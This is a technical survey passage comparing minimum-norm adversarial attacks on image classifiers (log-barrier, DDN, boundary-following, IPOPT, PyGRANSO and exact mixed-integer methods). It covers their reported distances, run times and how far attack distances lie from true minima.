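Finlay and colleagues attacked 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 500 from ImageNet. They compared their attack with the Carlini–Wagner attack, PGD and the Boundary attack, which uses no gradients and needs only the predicted class. The mean l2 distances on undefended networks were as follows.

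| Network | Log barrier | Carlini–Wagner | PGD | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.29 | 1.27 | 2.54 | 1.41 |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN | 0.163 | 0.172 | 0.318 | 0.163 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt | 0.121 | 0.239 | 0.688 | 0.111 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.382 | 0.886 | 0.421 | 1.55 |

The log-barrier attack was best on ImageNet and tied for best on AllCNN. On MNIST it was 1.6% worse than Carlini–Wagner, a gap about the size of the swings in the affine example.

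It is more surprising that it loses to the Boundary attack on ResNeXt, because the Boundary attack has much less information. Masked gradients may be the reason, but the final λ could account for much of the difference. On an affine classifier with a true distance of 0.111, the barrier minimiser at the final λ lies at 0.119.

The attack did best on images that need large perturbations. On ImageNet, it found adversarial examples within a distance of 1 for 98.4% of images, compared with 90.0% for PGD and 74.9% for Carlini–Wagner. On ResNeXt, its distances had a variance of 0.007, compared with 0.19 for Carlini–Wagner, whose high mean therefore came partly from a minority of very bad results. The competing attacks used the Foolbox library's default settings, except for a limit of 5,000 iterations for the Boundary attack, and some would probably have done better with tuning.

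### Results in l∞

Like PDGD, the attack needs a gradient of the norm, which is little help in l∞. Finlay and colleagues therefore replace the l∞ norm, which is the largest change, with an average of all the changes, using weights that grow exponentially with the size of the change. For changes of 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.276 with a moderate exponent and almost 0.3 with a large one.

On MNIST the log-barrier attack's mean l∞ distance was 0.157, against 0.249 for the iterative fast gradient sign method, a fixed-budget attack that moves every pixel value by the same amount in each step. Its distances were also smaller on both CIFAR-10 networks (0.0051 against 0.0270 on ResNeXt). On ImageNet its mean distance was more than five times as large as the other method's, at 0.0127 against 0.0024. Finlay and colleagues call the ImageNet difference slight, which is true of the share of images misclassified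 at 8/255 (95.2% against 99.6%) but not of the distances.

Later in 2019, Pooladian and colleagues, including all three inventors of the attack, reran it at its default settings. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified within the stated l∞ distance.

| Network and distance | Log barrier, first paper | Log barrier, rerun | ProxLogBarrier | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.8 | 73.9 | 100 | 80.9 |
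| MNIST, adversarially trained, 0.3 | 95.4 | 11.9 | 32.9 | 23.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98.7 | 93.1 | 98.6 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, 8/255 | 48.1 | 28.3 | 44.1 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet, 8/255 | 95.2 | 7.7 | 33.8 | 98.6 |

Possible differences between the networks and images can hardly explain a fall from 95.2% to 7.7%. In the rerun on ImageNet, 7.6% of images were already misclassified at 2/255, so the attack fooled the network on almost no additional images between the two distances. Its median distance was 0.616, more than half the full range of a pixel. In an earlier version of the paper, Pooladian and colleagues wrote that the smoothed norm "required far too many iterations to make progress".

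The rerun also undermines a conclusion of the first paper. Finlay and colleagues had fooled the undefended network on 90% of MNIST images within a distance of 0.227, and the adversarially trained one within 0.285. They argued that such training did little to increase the distance needed to fool the network on every image. But in the rerun, the attack fooled the trained network on only 11.9% of images within 0.3. The best attacks that Pintor and colleagues tested agree better with the rerun, with median l∞ distances of 0.134 on an undefended MNIST network and 0.330 on the one that Madry and colleagues had trained.

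ProxLogBarrier replaces the gradient of the norm with a proximal step, as PDPGD does, so it needs no smoothed norm. It improved on the original attack in l∞ on every network in the table, and in l2 it cut the median distance on CIFAR-10 from 0.202 to 0.115. On ImageNet in l∞, though, its median distance of 0.067 was 27 times that of PGD. Its best results were for the number of changed pixels, with a median of 6 on MNIST, against 11 for the next-best attack.

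### The softmax-temperature test

Finlay and colleagues also tested their attack on overconfident networks, whose gradients can vanish. They changed the softmax temperature T, which does not move the decision boundary, and report that a higher T pushed the probabilities towards 0 and 1. Their T probably multiplies the logits, because a higher T would have the opposite effect under the usual convention of dividing the logits by T.

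On MNIST with T = 2, the attack did slightly better than before, causing 99.8% of images to be misclassified at an l∞ distance of 0.3, while the rate for the iterative sign method fell from 62.5% to 32.9%. On CIFAR-10 with T = 20, the log-barrier attack's rate at 8/255 fell from 98.7% to 54.4%, and the distance needed to misclassify 90% of images rose from 0.008 to 0.153. The sign method did worse, at 43.9%, and never reached 90%. Finlay and colleagues conclude that their attack "easily overcomes gradient obfuscation" on both datasets. That claim is much too strong for CIFAR-10, because the distance the attack needed grew almost twentyfold even though the network's true minimal distances had not changed.

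They attribute the attack's resistance to the barrier being inactive far from the boundary. There, the attack only shortens the perturbation, which requires no gradient from the network. The barrier takes effect once the image is close to the boundary.

The same explanation suggests why the attack performed poorly at T = 20. If it had used logits, multiplying them by T would have only added a constant to the logarithm, leaving every step from a given start the same. The change in the results therefore suggests that it used probabilities. With two classes and a logit gap s, the slope of the barrier per unit of λ is then T / sinh(Ts). At s = 1 this is 0.85 for T = 1 but only 0.00000008 for T = 20, while at s = 0.01 it is close to 100 for both. A larger T thus confines the barrier to a thin layer along the boundary, and a step can jump over it before the gradient has affected the direction.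 Backtracking then returns the image to the misclassified side along the same line.

Using logits avoids this problem, and ProxLogBarrier normally does so. On ImageNet, however, Pooladian and colleagues found that probabilities worked better.

### No comparison with DDN

Finlay and colleagues say their average distances are similar to or better than those of all state-of-the-art attacks, but they did not test DDN, which Rony and colleagues had posted in November 2018, four months before the first version of the log-barrier paper. The ProxLogBarrier paper also leaves out DDN.

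The log-barrier attack and DDN can be compared only indirectly, through Carlini–Wagner. On MNIST, the log-barrier attack's mean distance was 1.6% above Carlini–Wagner's, and DDN's with 1,000 steps was 2% above it. DDN used a third as many gradients. These results are not evidence that either attack is better, because the networks and the Carlini–Wagner settings differed. Comparisons on the other datasets are even less informative, because Carlini–Wagner did poorly in the log-barrier paper's tests on ResNeXt and ImageNet.

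A more recent benchmark does not settle the matter. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, ran 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks with the same limit on network passes. DDN came first in l2 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the log-barrier attack does not appear among the works they cite. (The group includes developers of DDN and FMN.)

### Following the boundary

*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) presents another attack that starts from a misclassified image. It moves along the boundary instead of approaching it from inside the misclassified region.

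The start is the closest image in the dataset that the network assigns to a different class. A short binary search, like the one in FMN, then brings it close to the boundary. At each iteration, the attack computes the margin and its gradient there and chooses the step that brings the image as close as possible to the original, under three conditions:

- The new image lies on the linearised boundary.
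- Every pixel value stays within the box.
- The step is no longer than a set limit, the trust region, because the linear approximation is reliable only nearby.

The method works for the l0, l1, l2 and l∞ norms, with a specialized solver for each. It is not an interior-point method, because its boundary condition is an equality and an iterate can land slightly on either side of the boundary.

In the curved example, suppose the binary search ends at (0.5, 0.5), on the boundary at a distance of 0.707. If the trust region is large enough, the first step goes to (0.3, 0.6), at a distance of 0.671. The second goes to (0.254, 0.611), at 0.6615, which is within 0.02% of the true distance. The log-barrier attack needs many more steps because it shortens the perturbation by only 1% at a time.

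Brendel and colleagues compared their attack with DDN and Carlini–Wagner, taking each attack's best result for each image over five repetitions and many settings. On the MNIST network of Madry and colleagues, their attack had a median l2 distance of 1.15, against 1.59 for DDN and 3.24 for Carlini–Wagner. On an undefended ImageNet network, the medians were 0.13 for their attack, 0.24 for DDN and 0.14 for Carlini–Wagner. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the three medians were within 4% of each other. Their attack usually came close to its final l2 distance in 10 to 20 queries.

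Repetitions mattered more than settings. Using one setting instead of eight made the results about 4% worse, and also cutting the repetitions to one made them 15–19% worse in total.

Pintor and colleagues, including Brendel, later tested the attack with three random starts per image. On the Madry MNIST network, its median of 1.34 was again lower than DDN's, but higher than FMN's. On CROWN-IBP, its median was 1.61, about twice DDN's. With one setting for all images, its median rose to 4.57, compared with 1.15 for DDN.

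This attack was among the worst in *AttackBench*. Foolbox's version succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images in l2, and the original code crashed whenever some images in a batch lacked a misclassified starting point. The Foolbox runs averaged 624 forward passes but only 36 gradient computations, so most of the forward passes were probably used to search for a starting point, often without finding one. Using a photograph of another class as the starting point, as Brendel and colleagues did, avoids most of these failures.

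## General-purpose interior-point solvers with the network as a constraint

The log-barrier attack became unstable near the decision boundary because its gradient steps had a fixed size. Interior-point solvers for engineering problems take Newton steps instead and test each step before accepting it. We can apply such a solver to a classifier by giving it the minimum-norm problem with the network as one of the constraints. The usual choice is IPOPT, an open-source solver from the COIN-OR project.

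### How IPOPT works

According to COIN-OR's *Ipopt Documentation*, the objective and constraints should be twice continuously differentiable. The margin function isn't, because the highest-scoring wrong class varies with the input. A targeted attack avoids this problem by using a separate constraint for each class other than the target. The l1 norm also has corners, wherever a pixel is unchanged. We can remove them by writing each pixel's change as the difference of two nonnegative variables and minimising the sum of these variables.

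For one smooth margin m and the squared l2 norm, leaving out the box, the solver proceeds as follows.

1. It turns m(x + δ) ≤ 0 into the equation m(x + δ) + s = 0, where s ≥ 0 is a new variable, the slack. COMSOL's *The IPOPT Solver*, a manual page from a maker of simulation software, describes this reformulation for general constraints.
2. It replaces the bound s ≥ 0 by a barrier, −λ log s, in the objective.
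3. It sets up the conditions for a minimum of the barrier problem: 2δ + ν∇m(x + δ) = 0, m(x + δ) + s = 0 and νs = λ, where ν is a Lagrange multiplier.
4. It linearises these equations at the current point and solves them for the changes in δ, s and ν. This is the Newton step.
5. It shortens the step until s and ν stay positive and either the constraint violation or the barrier objective improves enough.
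6. When the conditions nearly hold, it lowers λ and continues from there.

The first condition in step 3 is the perpendicularity condition again. Treating ν as a separate unknown makes the method stable close to the boundary. In the affine example with a true distance of 1, suppose Newton's method starts from the minimiser for λ = 0.1, a perturbation of length 1.048, and solves the problem for the last barrier weight, 0.0018. The length falls to 1.0029 after one step and 1.0009 after two, which matches the new minimiser to four decimals. Without ν as a separate unknown, the first Newton step would have length 0.74, although the boundary is only 0.048 away.

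IPOPT keeps the slack positive throughout, but the equation m + s = 0 has to hold only at the end. Unlike the log-barrier attack, IPOPT can therefore start from the original image. However, if a run stops early, the image it returns may still be correctly classified.

### What the success message certifies

According to COIN-OR, IPOPT stops when a scaled measure of the errors in the optimality conditions falls below a tolerance and each type of error also meets an absolute limit. It then prints "Optimal Solution Found", which COIN-OR defines as a "(locally) optimal point within the desired tolerances". The message "Solved To Acceptable Level" means that the run met only a looser tolerance. Artelys' *Termination criteria* describes a similar first-order test for Knitro, a commercial solver.

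This test is much better than stopping after a fixed number of steps, as DDN does, but it doesn't prove that the point is even a local minimum. In the curved example, a run that starts exactly at the original image ends at (1, 0), as DeepFool did. All the errors are zero there, so IPOPT reports success at a distance of 1 instead of 0.66.

IPOPT has some protection against such points. Before accepting a Newton direction, it counts the positive and negative eigenvalues of the matrix in the linear system. If the counts are wrong, it adds a multiple of the identity matrix to correct the curvature. Near (1, 0), an uncorrected Newton step would pull a slightly displaced perturbation back onto the first axis, while the corrected step pushes it away. The correction makes such a false minimum unlikely in practice, but the check covers only local curvature.

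The tolerance also allows a small constraint violation, so the returned image can lie just on the correctly classified side of the boundary and needs a final check with the network.

### Full-space and reduced-space formulations

*Nonlinear Optimization with GPU-Accelerated Neural Network Constraints* (Parker, Dowson and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of including the network in the problem, using handwritten digits as the test case.

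In the full-space formulation, each neuron contributes two variables, its input and its output, and a simple equation for each. For a network with 18 million parameters, the solver gets 22,000 variables, 21,000 constraints and a matrix of first derivatives with 18 million nonzero entries.

In the reduced-space formulation, the only variables are the image, the network's ten outputs, and those for the norm. The network is a single function, and PyTorch computes its values and derivatives, on a GPU if one is available. The problem has about 2,000 variables and 805 constraints regardless of the network's size. An earlier paper, *Formulations and scalability of neural network surrogates in nonlinear optimization problems* (2024), calls this version "gray-box" and finds it the most scalable. The paper reserves "reduced-space" for a version in which the modelling software handles the whole network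 as one formula.

The solver also needs second derivatives of the outputs, weighted by their multipliers. Parker and colleagues append the weighted sum of the outputs to the network as an extra linear layer and differentiate that single number twice. This avoids the wasteful step of computing a 784 × 784 matrix for each output and then adding the matrices up.

### The 2025 experiment

Parker and colleagues trained six MNIST classifiers with seven layers each and test accuracies of at least 95%. The hidden layers had between 128 and 8,192 neurons. All the activation functions were smooth: the hyperbolic tangent in five networks, the sigmoid in the largest, and a softmax at the end of each. The problem was to

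minimise ‖x − x_ref‖₁ subject to y = NN(x) and y_t ≥ 0.6,

where x_ref is the original image and y_t is the probability of a chosen wrong class. They ran IPOPT with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and a limit of five hours. The results list one solve per network and configuration, with the number of iterations in brackets here.

| Parameters | Full-space, CPU | Reduced-space, CPU | Reduced-space, GPU | l1 distances, in the same order |
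|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167,000 | 19 s (290) | 3 s (28) | 2 s (28) | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 |
| 1 million | 348 s (1,157) | 4 s (43) | 4 s (43) | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 |
| 5 million | 11,536 s (2,110) | 10 s (77) | 5 s (67) | 6.1, 5.9, 5.9 |
| 18 million | over 5 h | 63 s (147) | 12 s (149) | –, 4.7, 4.8 |
| 70 million | – | 58 s (80) | 8 s (82) | –, 2.0, 2.0 |
| 274 million | – | 45 s (31) | 3 s (28) | –, 5.3, 5.3 |

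The full-space formulation solved only the three smallest problems. On the network with 5 million parameters, it took more than three hours, while the reduced-space formulation took ten seconds. More than 99% of the full-space time was spent in the solver, which Parker and colleagues attribute to solving the large linear systems. The full-space formulation also needed 10 to 27 times as many iterations as the reduced-space one, and they note that there is no theoretical explanation for this yet.

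With the reduced-space formulation, the solver spent most of its time computing second derivatives, which a GPU does much faster. (The paper reports a ninefold speed-up on the largest network, but its solve times imply about fifteenfold.) The iteration counts understate how much computation the method needs. Computing a matrix of second derivatives for 784 pixels takes roughly as much work as computing 784 gradients, so 28 iterations are equivalent to about 22,000 gradients, while DDN typically uses 100 to 1,000 gradients.

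The method also needs more memory as the image gets larger. The second derivatives form a symmetric matrix, so only half of it has to be stored. That half has about 300,000 entries for MNIST, 4.7 million for CIFAR-10 and 11 billion for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which would take about 90 gigabytes in double precision. The experiment therefore shows that the method can handle very large networks, but only on small images.

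The two formulations describe the same problem, but on the 5-million-parameter network they gave distances of 6.1 and 5.9. Both runs converged, so convergence did not guarantee the global minimum in at least one of them. With one solve per configuration, we can't tell how often this happens.

These distances also differ from distances to the decision boundary. A target probability of 0.6 leaves at most 0.4 for any other class, so the target's logit must exceed every other logit by at least ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. In the two-pixel example at (0.6, 0.3), this raises the l2 distance from 0.2 to 0.281. The excess is smaller for networks whose scores change quickly near the boundary. Fixing the target class can lengthen the perturbation further. But the printed problem has no box constraint, which can make the distance too short. Parker and colleagues report no comparison with DDN or any other attack,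 so it isn't known whether IPOPT finds shorter perturbations.

Better linear algebra would help the full-space formulation somewhat. Each layer depends only on the one before it, so the method in *Exploiting block triangular submatrices in KKT systems* (Parker, Garcia and Bent, 2026) can handle the network's equations layer by layer, much like a forward pass. A standard solver instead creates several times as many nonzero entries as the original matrix had. On the linear systems from ten iterations of the same MNIST problem, the method was 2.9 times as fast as the standard solver for the 18-million-parameter network and 1.7 times as fast for the 5-million one, but four times slower for the 1-million one. Even if the gain of 1.7 held for a whole run, the 11,536-second solve would still take nearly two hours.

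### Why ReLU networks are harder

All six networks in the 2025 experiment were smooth. With a ReLU network, the solver's stopping test can fail even at the exact solution if the network isn't differentiable there.

Suppose the margin is m(δ) = 1 − δ₁ + |δ₂|, where two ReLU units can compute the absolute value. The misclassified region is a wedge with its tip at (1, 0), so the tip is the minimal perturbation. The gradient of m is (−1, 1) just above the tip and (−1, −1) just below it. The first optimality condition requires some multiple of this gradient to cancel 2δ = (2, 0), but every multiplier leaves an error of at least 1 in one of the two components. A solver can therefore get arbitrarily close to the tip and still fail its optimality test.

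Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer (2021), in *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates*, observed this kind of failure when they used IPOPT with a ReLU network that predicted engine emissions. After 3,000 iterations, the error in this condition was still high and the solver was jumping between solutions of similar quality. When they replaced ReLU with swish, a smooth function, IPOPT converged in 25 iterations.

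The zero second derivatives between the creases are also a problem, because IPOPT then treats the network as affine at each step. For l2 distance, its Newton steps move toward the point on the linearised boundary closest to the original image. The FAB attack uses the same projection and needs much less computation.

Switching to smooth activations solves both problems, but it changes the network, so it can't directly test an existing ReLU network. One could instead attack a smooth copy and check the result on the original. Swish, a/(1 + e^(−βa)), approaches ReLU as β grows and differs from it by at most about 0.28/β. However, its curvature at zero is β/2, so increasing β to make the copy more accurate also makes its bends sharper.

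### Complementarity formulations

ReLU can also be written exactly with smooth constraints. For a neuron with input z, we introduce two variables p and q with

p − q = z, p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, pq = 0,

and use p as the output. An input of 3 gives p = 3 and q = 0, and an input of −2 gives p = 0 and q = 2. The last equation, the complementarity constraint, forces at least one of the two to be zero.

This constraint is awkward for an interior-point method because the method keeps p and q strictly positive, so their product can't be zero. In practice, the solver allows a tiny positive product. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) suggests a limit between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵.

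Yang and colleagues prove that, under a mild geometric condition, the new problem has the same stationary points as the original if a neuron exactly at its crease may have any slope between 0 and 1. In the wedge example, giving the two units equal slopes makes the gradient (−1, 0), and the optimality condition holds with ν = 2.

The tests of both versions used ten small MNIST networks, with 100 digits each. For each digit, IPOPT had to find the closest image in l2 that the network would classify as a zero, with a probability at least 1.2 times that of any other class. Each run started from a digit that the network already classified as a zero. "Solved" means that IPOPT found a valid image closer than the starting one, and the averages include only solved runs. The complementarity version solved all 1,000 cases, and the version with the ReLU network as a single function solved 944. Five of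 the ten networks show the pattern.

| Hidden layers | Complementarity: average objective | Time | Single function: solved | Average objective | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.80 | 0.3 s | 88 | 1.80 | 36 s |
| 100 | 2.18 | 23 s | 92 | 2.09 | 30 s |
| 20, 20 | 1.22 | 0.8 s | 100 | 4.04 | 27 s |
| 60, 60 | 1.88 | 14 s | 100 | 12.61 | 30 s |
| 100, 100 | 1.78 | 57 s | 100 | 1.83 | 35 s |

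The single-function version was erratic. On the network with two layers of 60 neurons, it always found a valid image, but its average objective was nearly seven times that of the complementarity version. The complementarity version's average objective was within 2% of the proven minimum on the three networks where a mixed-integer solver finished every case. But the complementarity version is a full-space formulation, and its solve time rose from 0.3 to 57 seconds as the network grew from 20 to 200 hidden neurons.

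Li and colleagues use IPOPT with the same formulation to find the lowest margin within a fixed l∞ budget. On 100 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 0.03, IPOPT's margins were on average 0.003 above the reference minimum, against 0.204 for PGD. The reference came from a mixed-integer solver, and many of its runs hit their time limit. PGD also ran for only 0.002 seconds per image, while IPOPT took up to 30 seconds even on the easier cases. The margin at any image within the budget is a valid upper bound on the lowest margin, although Li and colleagues count PGD as giving no bound when it finds no misclassified image.

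Under standard conditions, if no neuron ends exactly at its crease, the solution is provably the best one within its affine region. This guarantee is stronger than ordinary local optimality, but a neighbouring region may still contain a better point. Usually fewer than five neurons were at or near a crease.

### PyGRANSO

Another response is to use a solver designed for functions with creases. Liang, Mitchell and Sun (2022), in *NCVX*, introduced PyGRANSO, which needs derivatives only almost everywhere and gets them from PyTorch. It uses sequential quadratic programming rather than an interior-point method. At each iteration it minimises a quadratic model of the objective plus a penalty for violating the linearised constraints. It estimates curvature from changes in the gradient, so it doesn't need second derivatives. If a step would not reduce the constraint violation enough, it lowers the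 weight of the objective, so it doesn't need an outer search for a penalty constant.

Its stopping test checks whether some weighted average of the gradients from several recent iterates nearly meets the optimality condition. In the wedge example, averaging (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) gives (−1, 0), so the test can accept the tip as a solution.

Liang, Liang and colleagues adapted PyGRANSO to adversarial attacks in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). An image's thousands of pixel bounds make each quadratic problem slow to solve, so they combined these bounds into one constraint on the l2 norm of the violations. They ran 50 iterations from each of ten random starts, then restarted from the most promising one and allowed up to 4,000 iterations on CIFAR-10.

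The main argument for PyGRANSO is reliability. When FAB and APGD ran for more iterations than usual, many images reached their best result only after the default limit, and the number needed varied too much between images for any single limit to suit them all. PyGRANSO reports how far a result is from meeting the conditions for a solution, so a user can see which runs need more time.

On adversarially trained networks, its minimal distances were similar to FAB's in l2 and l∞ and shorter in l1. The last column gives the standard deviation of the difference between the two attacks on the same image.

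| Dataset and norm | FAB, mean | PyGRANSO, mean | Spread of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l1 | 13.92 | 12.02 | 5.24 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, l∞ | 0.0298 | 0.0298 | 0.007 |
| ImageNet-100, l1 | 435 | 408 | 71 |
| ImageNet-100, l2 | 6.75 | 6.71 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet-100, l∞ | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.002 |

The two attacks give similar distances on average but can differ greatly on single images. For l2 perturbations on CIFAR-10, the means differ by 2%, but the spread of the per-image difference is a quarter of the typical distance, so on some images one of the attacks was far from the minimum. PyGRANSO was faster than FAB in most of these tests but about ten times slower than APGD on fixed-budget problems.

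The stopping test was also fairly loose, with a tolerance of 0.01 for both stationarity and constraint violation. An image can pass while the network still classifies it correctly by a margin of 0.01. In l∞, where the solver minimises a separate variable t that should bound every pixel change, a pixel's change can exceed t by 0.01, which is a third of the average distance on CIFAR-10. The label and distance should therefore be measured again on the final image.

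Because PyGRANSO needs no projection, it can handle unusual distances such as the l8 norm, which lies between l2 and l∞. Liang and colleagues checked the minimal l8 distances it found for 60 CIFAR-10 images by running a fixed-budget attack on each image, with the budget set to 80% of that image's distance. Every attack would have failed if the distances had been minimal, but about four succeeded. For those images, the reported distance was at least 25% above the true minimum, unless the second attack exceeded its budget within the allowed tolerance.

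## How far attack distances lie from the true minimum

A second attack can prove that an attack distance is too long by finding a shorter one, as happened for about four of the 60 images in the PyGRANSO test. Measuring the excess requires the true minimum distance, which exact solvers can compute for small networks.

### Proved minima on a small network

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* compares the distances that the Carlini–Wagner attack finds with true minimum distances computed using Reluplex, a solver that extends the simplex method of linear programming to ReLU networks. Given an image, a wrong class and a distance, Reluplex either returns a point within that distance that the network assigns to the class, or proves that there is none. A binary search starts with the range from zero to the attack's distance and narrows it around the minimum until it is less than 0.001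 wide.

The network had 20,000 weights and only 72 hidden neurons, and classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. The experiment targeted all nine wrong classes for each of ten digits, for a total of 90 searches per norm. A second network of the same shape was trained adversarially. Reluplex needs linear constraints, so the tests cover l∞ and l1 but not l2. These results include only the searches that finished.

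| Network and norm | Finished, of 90 | Mean attack distance | Mean true distance | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, l∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Normal, l1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, l∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, l1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column averages the percentage gaps from the individual searches, so it differs from the percentage gap between the two means. Excluding the normal network in l1, where only six searches finished, the attack's distances typically differed from the true minimum by 6% to 12%.

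Some individual results were much worse. In many searches the true distance was 30% or 40% below the attack distance, so the attack distance was 43% to 67% too long. Large errors also tended to occur on the same image. For one digit, a 9, the true distances on the adversarially trained network were 21% to 47% shorter than the attack's, because gradient descent had initially moved away from the nearest adversarial example for most target classes. Taking the best result over all target classes does not help much with such an image.

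The finished searches are also a biased sample. On the normal network in l∞, the 52 searches that ran out of time had a mean attack distance of about 0.078, nearly twice that of the finished ones. The measured gap therefore comes from images that are unusually close to the boundary.

Comparisons between networks were more reliable than the attack distances themselves. In the 35 cases where Reluplex finished the l∞ search on both networks, adversarial training raised the mean true distance by a factor of 4.2 and the mean attack distance by a factor of 4.3. However, the true distance fell in seven of these cases.

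### Mixed-integer solvers and the limits of size

Later studies mostly use mixed-integer programming, which handles linear constraints with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a binary variable a that records whether it is on. If its input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, four constraints define its output v:

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ u·a, v ≤ z − l(1 − a).

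Setting a ReLU's binary variable a to 0 forces its output v to be 0, and setting a to 1 forces v to equal its input z. The solver tries different settings of these variables and drops any group of settings that provably can't give a smaller perturbation than the best found so far. In the worst case, each additional ReLU doubles the number of settings the solver must try.

Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, show how quickly finding the exact minimum becomes difficult as networks grow. They looked for minimal l1 perturbations on MNIST, with five minutes for each of 100 problems per network. Their solver finished every problem on a network with 24 hidden units but only 7% on one with 70. When they first computed tighter bounds l and u for each neuron, it finished 67% on the 70-unit network. Networks with 104 and 186 hidden units took an hour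 or more per problem.

Tight limits can also make a binary variable unnecessary. Suppose a neuron computes z = x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, which is 0.8 at the image (0.6, 0.3). If each pixel can change by at most 0.1, z stays between 0.6 and 1.0, so the neuron is always on. If the pixels can take any valid value, z ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, so the neuron needs the binary variable.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) computed minimal perturbations 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. It also checked a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs in an average of 15 seconds per image, and only 0.31% of images hit the time limit.

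Exact solving is less practical than that number of ReLUs suggests. For this network, the solver only had to decide whether an adversarial example existed within an l∞ distance of 8/255, which is easier than finding the minimum. The network had also been trained to make such proofs easy, and it misclassified 73% of unaltered test images. Solving time depends heavily on the training method. Of two MNIST networks with the same 4,804 ReLUs, the one trained for provable robustness averaged 121 neurons that could switch on or off and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the one with ordinary adversarial training averaged 546 and took 136 seconds.

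Tjeng and colleagues also counted the adversarial examples that PGD, the fixed-budget attack, had missed. On one MNIST network with an l∞ budget of 0.1, the error rate measured with PGD was 4.1%, and the exact rate was 4.4%. At a budget of 0.4, the rates were 39.2% and 49.0%. PGD was most likely to miss an image whose true minimum distance was just below the budget, which is expected if PGD's perturbations are usually slightly longer than the minimum.

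In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) ran a much larger comparison with the same solver. They computed exact l∞ distances for about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, on nine networks per dataset. For each image, they kept the shortest perturbation found by any of seven attacks. These included DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner, PGD and the boundary-following attack of Brendel and colleagues, but not DDN.

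The mean distance from this pool was 4.1% above the true mean on MNIST and 2.2% above it on CIFAR-10. With faster settings the excess was 4.7% and 2.0%, so the extra computation made little difference. The fast runs took eight hours on a desktop computer. The rest of the experiment, including the exact solver, took 45,000 core-hours.

A straight line fitted to the attack distances and the true minimum distances explained more than 99% of the variation in the true distances. In principle, such a line could correct the distances from a pool of attacks. But fitting it requires exact distances for the same network, and nobody has these for a large network.

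These results are encouraging but limited. The solver failed to prove a minimum for 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images, and Marro and Lombardi left those out. Their networks had between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, while a Wide ResNet-28-10, a common test network for CIFAR-10, has about 36 million. Their CIFAR-10 networks also classified only 32% to 56% of unaltered images correctly. Exact solvers are still slow, as the timeouts in Li and colleagues' 2026 experiments show. The error of 2% to 4% was therefore measured only on small networks, and it may be much larger on the networks in most attack papers.

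### An error bound near the boundary

Brau and colleagues take a theoretical approach that does not depend on the size of the network. From the image, they follow a straight line in the direction in which the margin falls fastest, and measure the distance t at which it first meets the boundary. Since the line ends on the boundary, t is at least the true l2 distance d. Their theorem limits how much longer it can be. For every angle α between 0 and 45 degrees, there is a distance σ such that every image closer to the boundary than σ satisfies

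d ≤ t ≤ 2cos(α) · d.

The proof needs two things to hold within σ. Let p be the boundary point nearest to the image.

- The gradient at the image differs in direction from the gradient at p by less than α.
- Within a distance d of p, the boundary stays within d·cos(2α) of the flat plane that touches it at p.

The image is at a distance d from that plane. To be sure of crossing the boundary, the line has to reach the plane and continue for another d·cos(2α) beyond it. It may run at an angle of up to α to the shortest route, so its length is at most

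d(1 + cos 2α) / cos α = 2cos(α) · d.

A larger angle gives a better bound because the second condition becomes stricter as α grows, and at 45 degrees it would require a perfectly flat boundary. The factor always lies between √2 (about 1.41) and 2. The actual error shrinks to zero as an image approaches a smooth boundary, so the theorem's bound is loose there.

Brau and colleagues also derive a value of σ that is certain to be small enough. It depends on the ratio of the smallest gradient norm near the boundary to the largest norm of the second derivatives. The widest zone they can guarantee is about 0.135 times this ratio, and at that width the factor is 1.461.

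In the earlier curved example, with margin 1 − δ₁ − 2δ₂², the gradient norm is at least 1 and the second derivatives have norm 4, so the guarantee holds only within 0.034 of the boundary. The original image is 0.66 from the boundary, but the line along its gradient meets the boundary at a distance of 1. This is 1.51 times the true distance, which exceeds the guaranteed factor of 1.461. If we start halfway to the nearest boundary point, t is only 4% longer than d, even though we are still about ten times too far away for the guarantee to apply.

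The theorem assumes that the classifier is infinitely differentiable, that its gradient is never zero on the boundary, and that the boundary doesn't extend to infinity. A ReLU network violates the first assumption, so Brau and colleagues suggest treating it as an approximation of a smooth function. But a smooth function that closely matches a ReLU network has very large second derivatives near the network's creases, which shrinks the region where the guarantee holds to almost nothing.

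Even for a smooth network, nobody can compute the smallest gradient and the largest second derivative over the whole boundary, so Brau and colleagues estimate σ from data. They compute the ratio of t to a reference distance on 60% of the test images, and set σ to the smallest reference distance at which the ratio exceeds the chosen factor. This tends to overestimate σ, because the ratio for an image outside the sample may exceed the factor at a smaller distance. The reference distances come from the iterative penalty method, so they are upper bounds on the true distances, which makes the ratios look better than they are.

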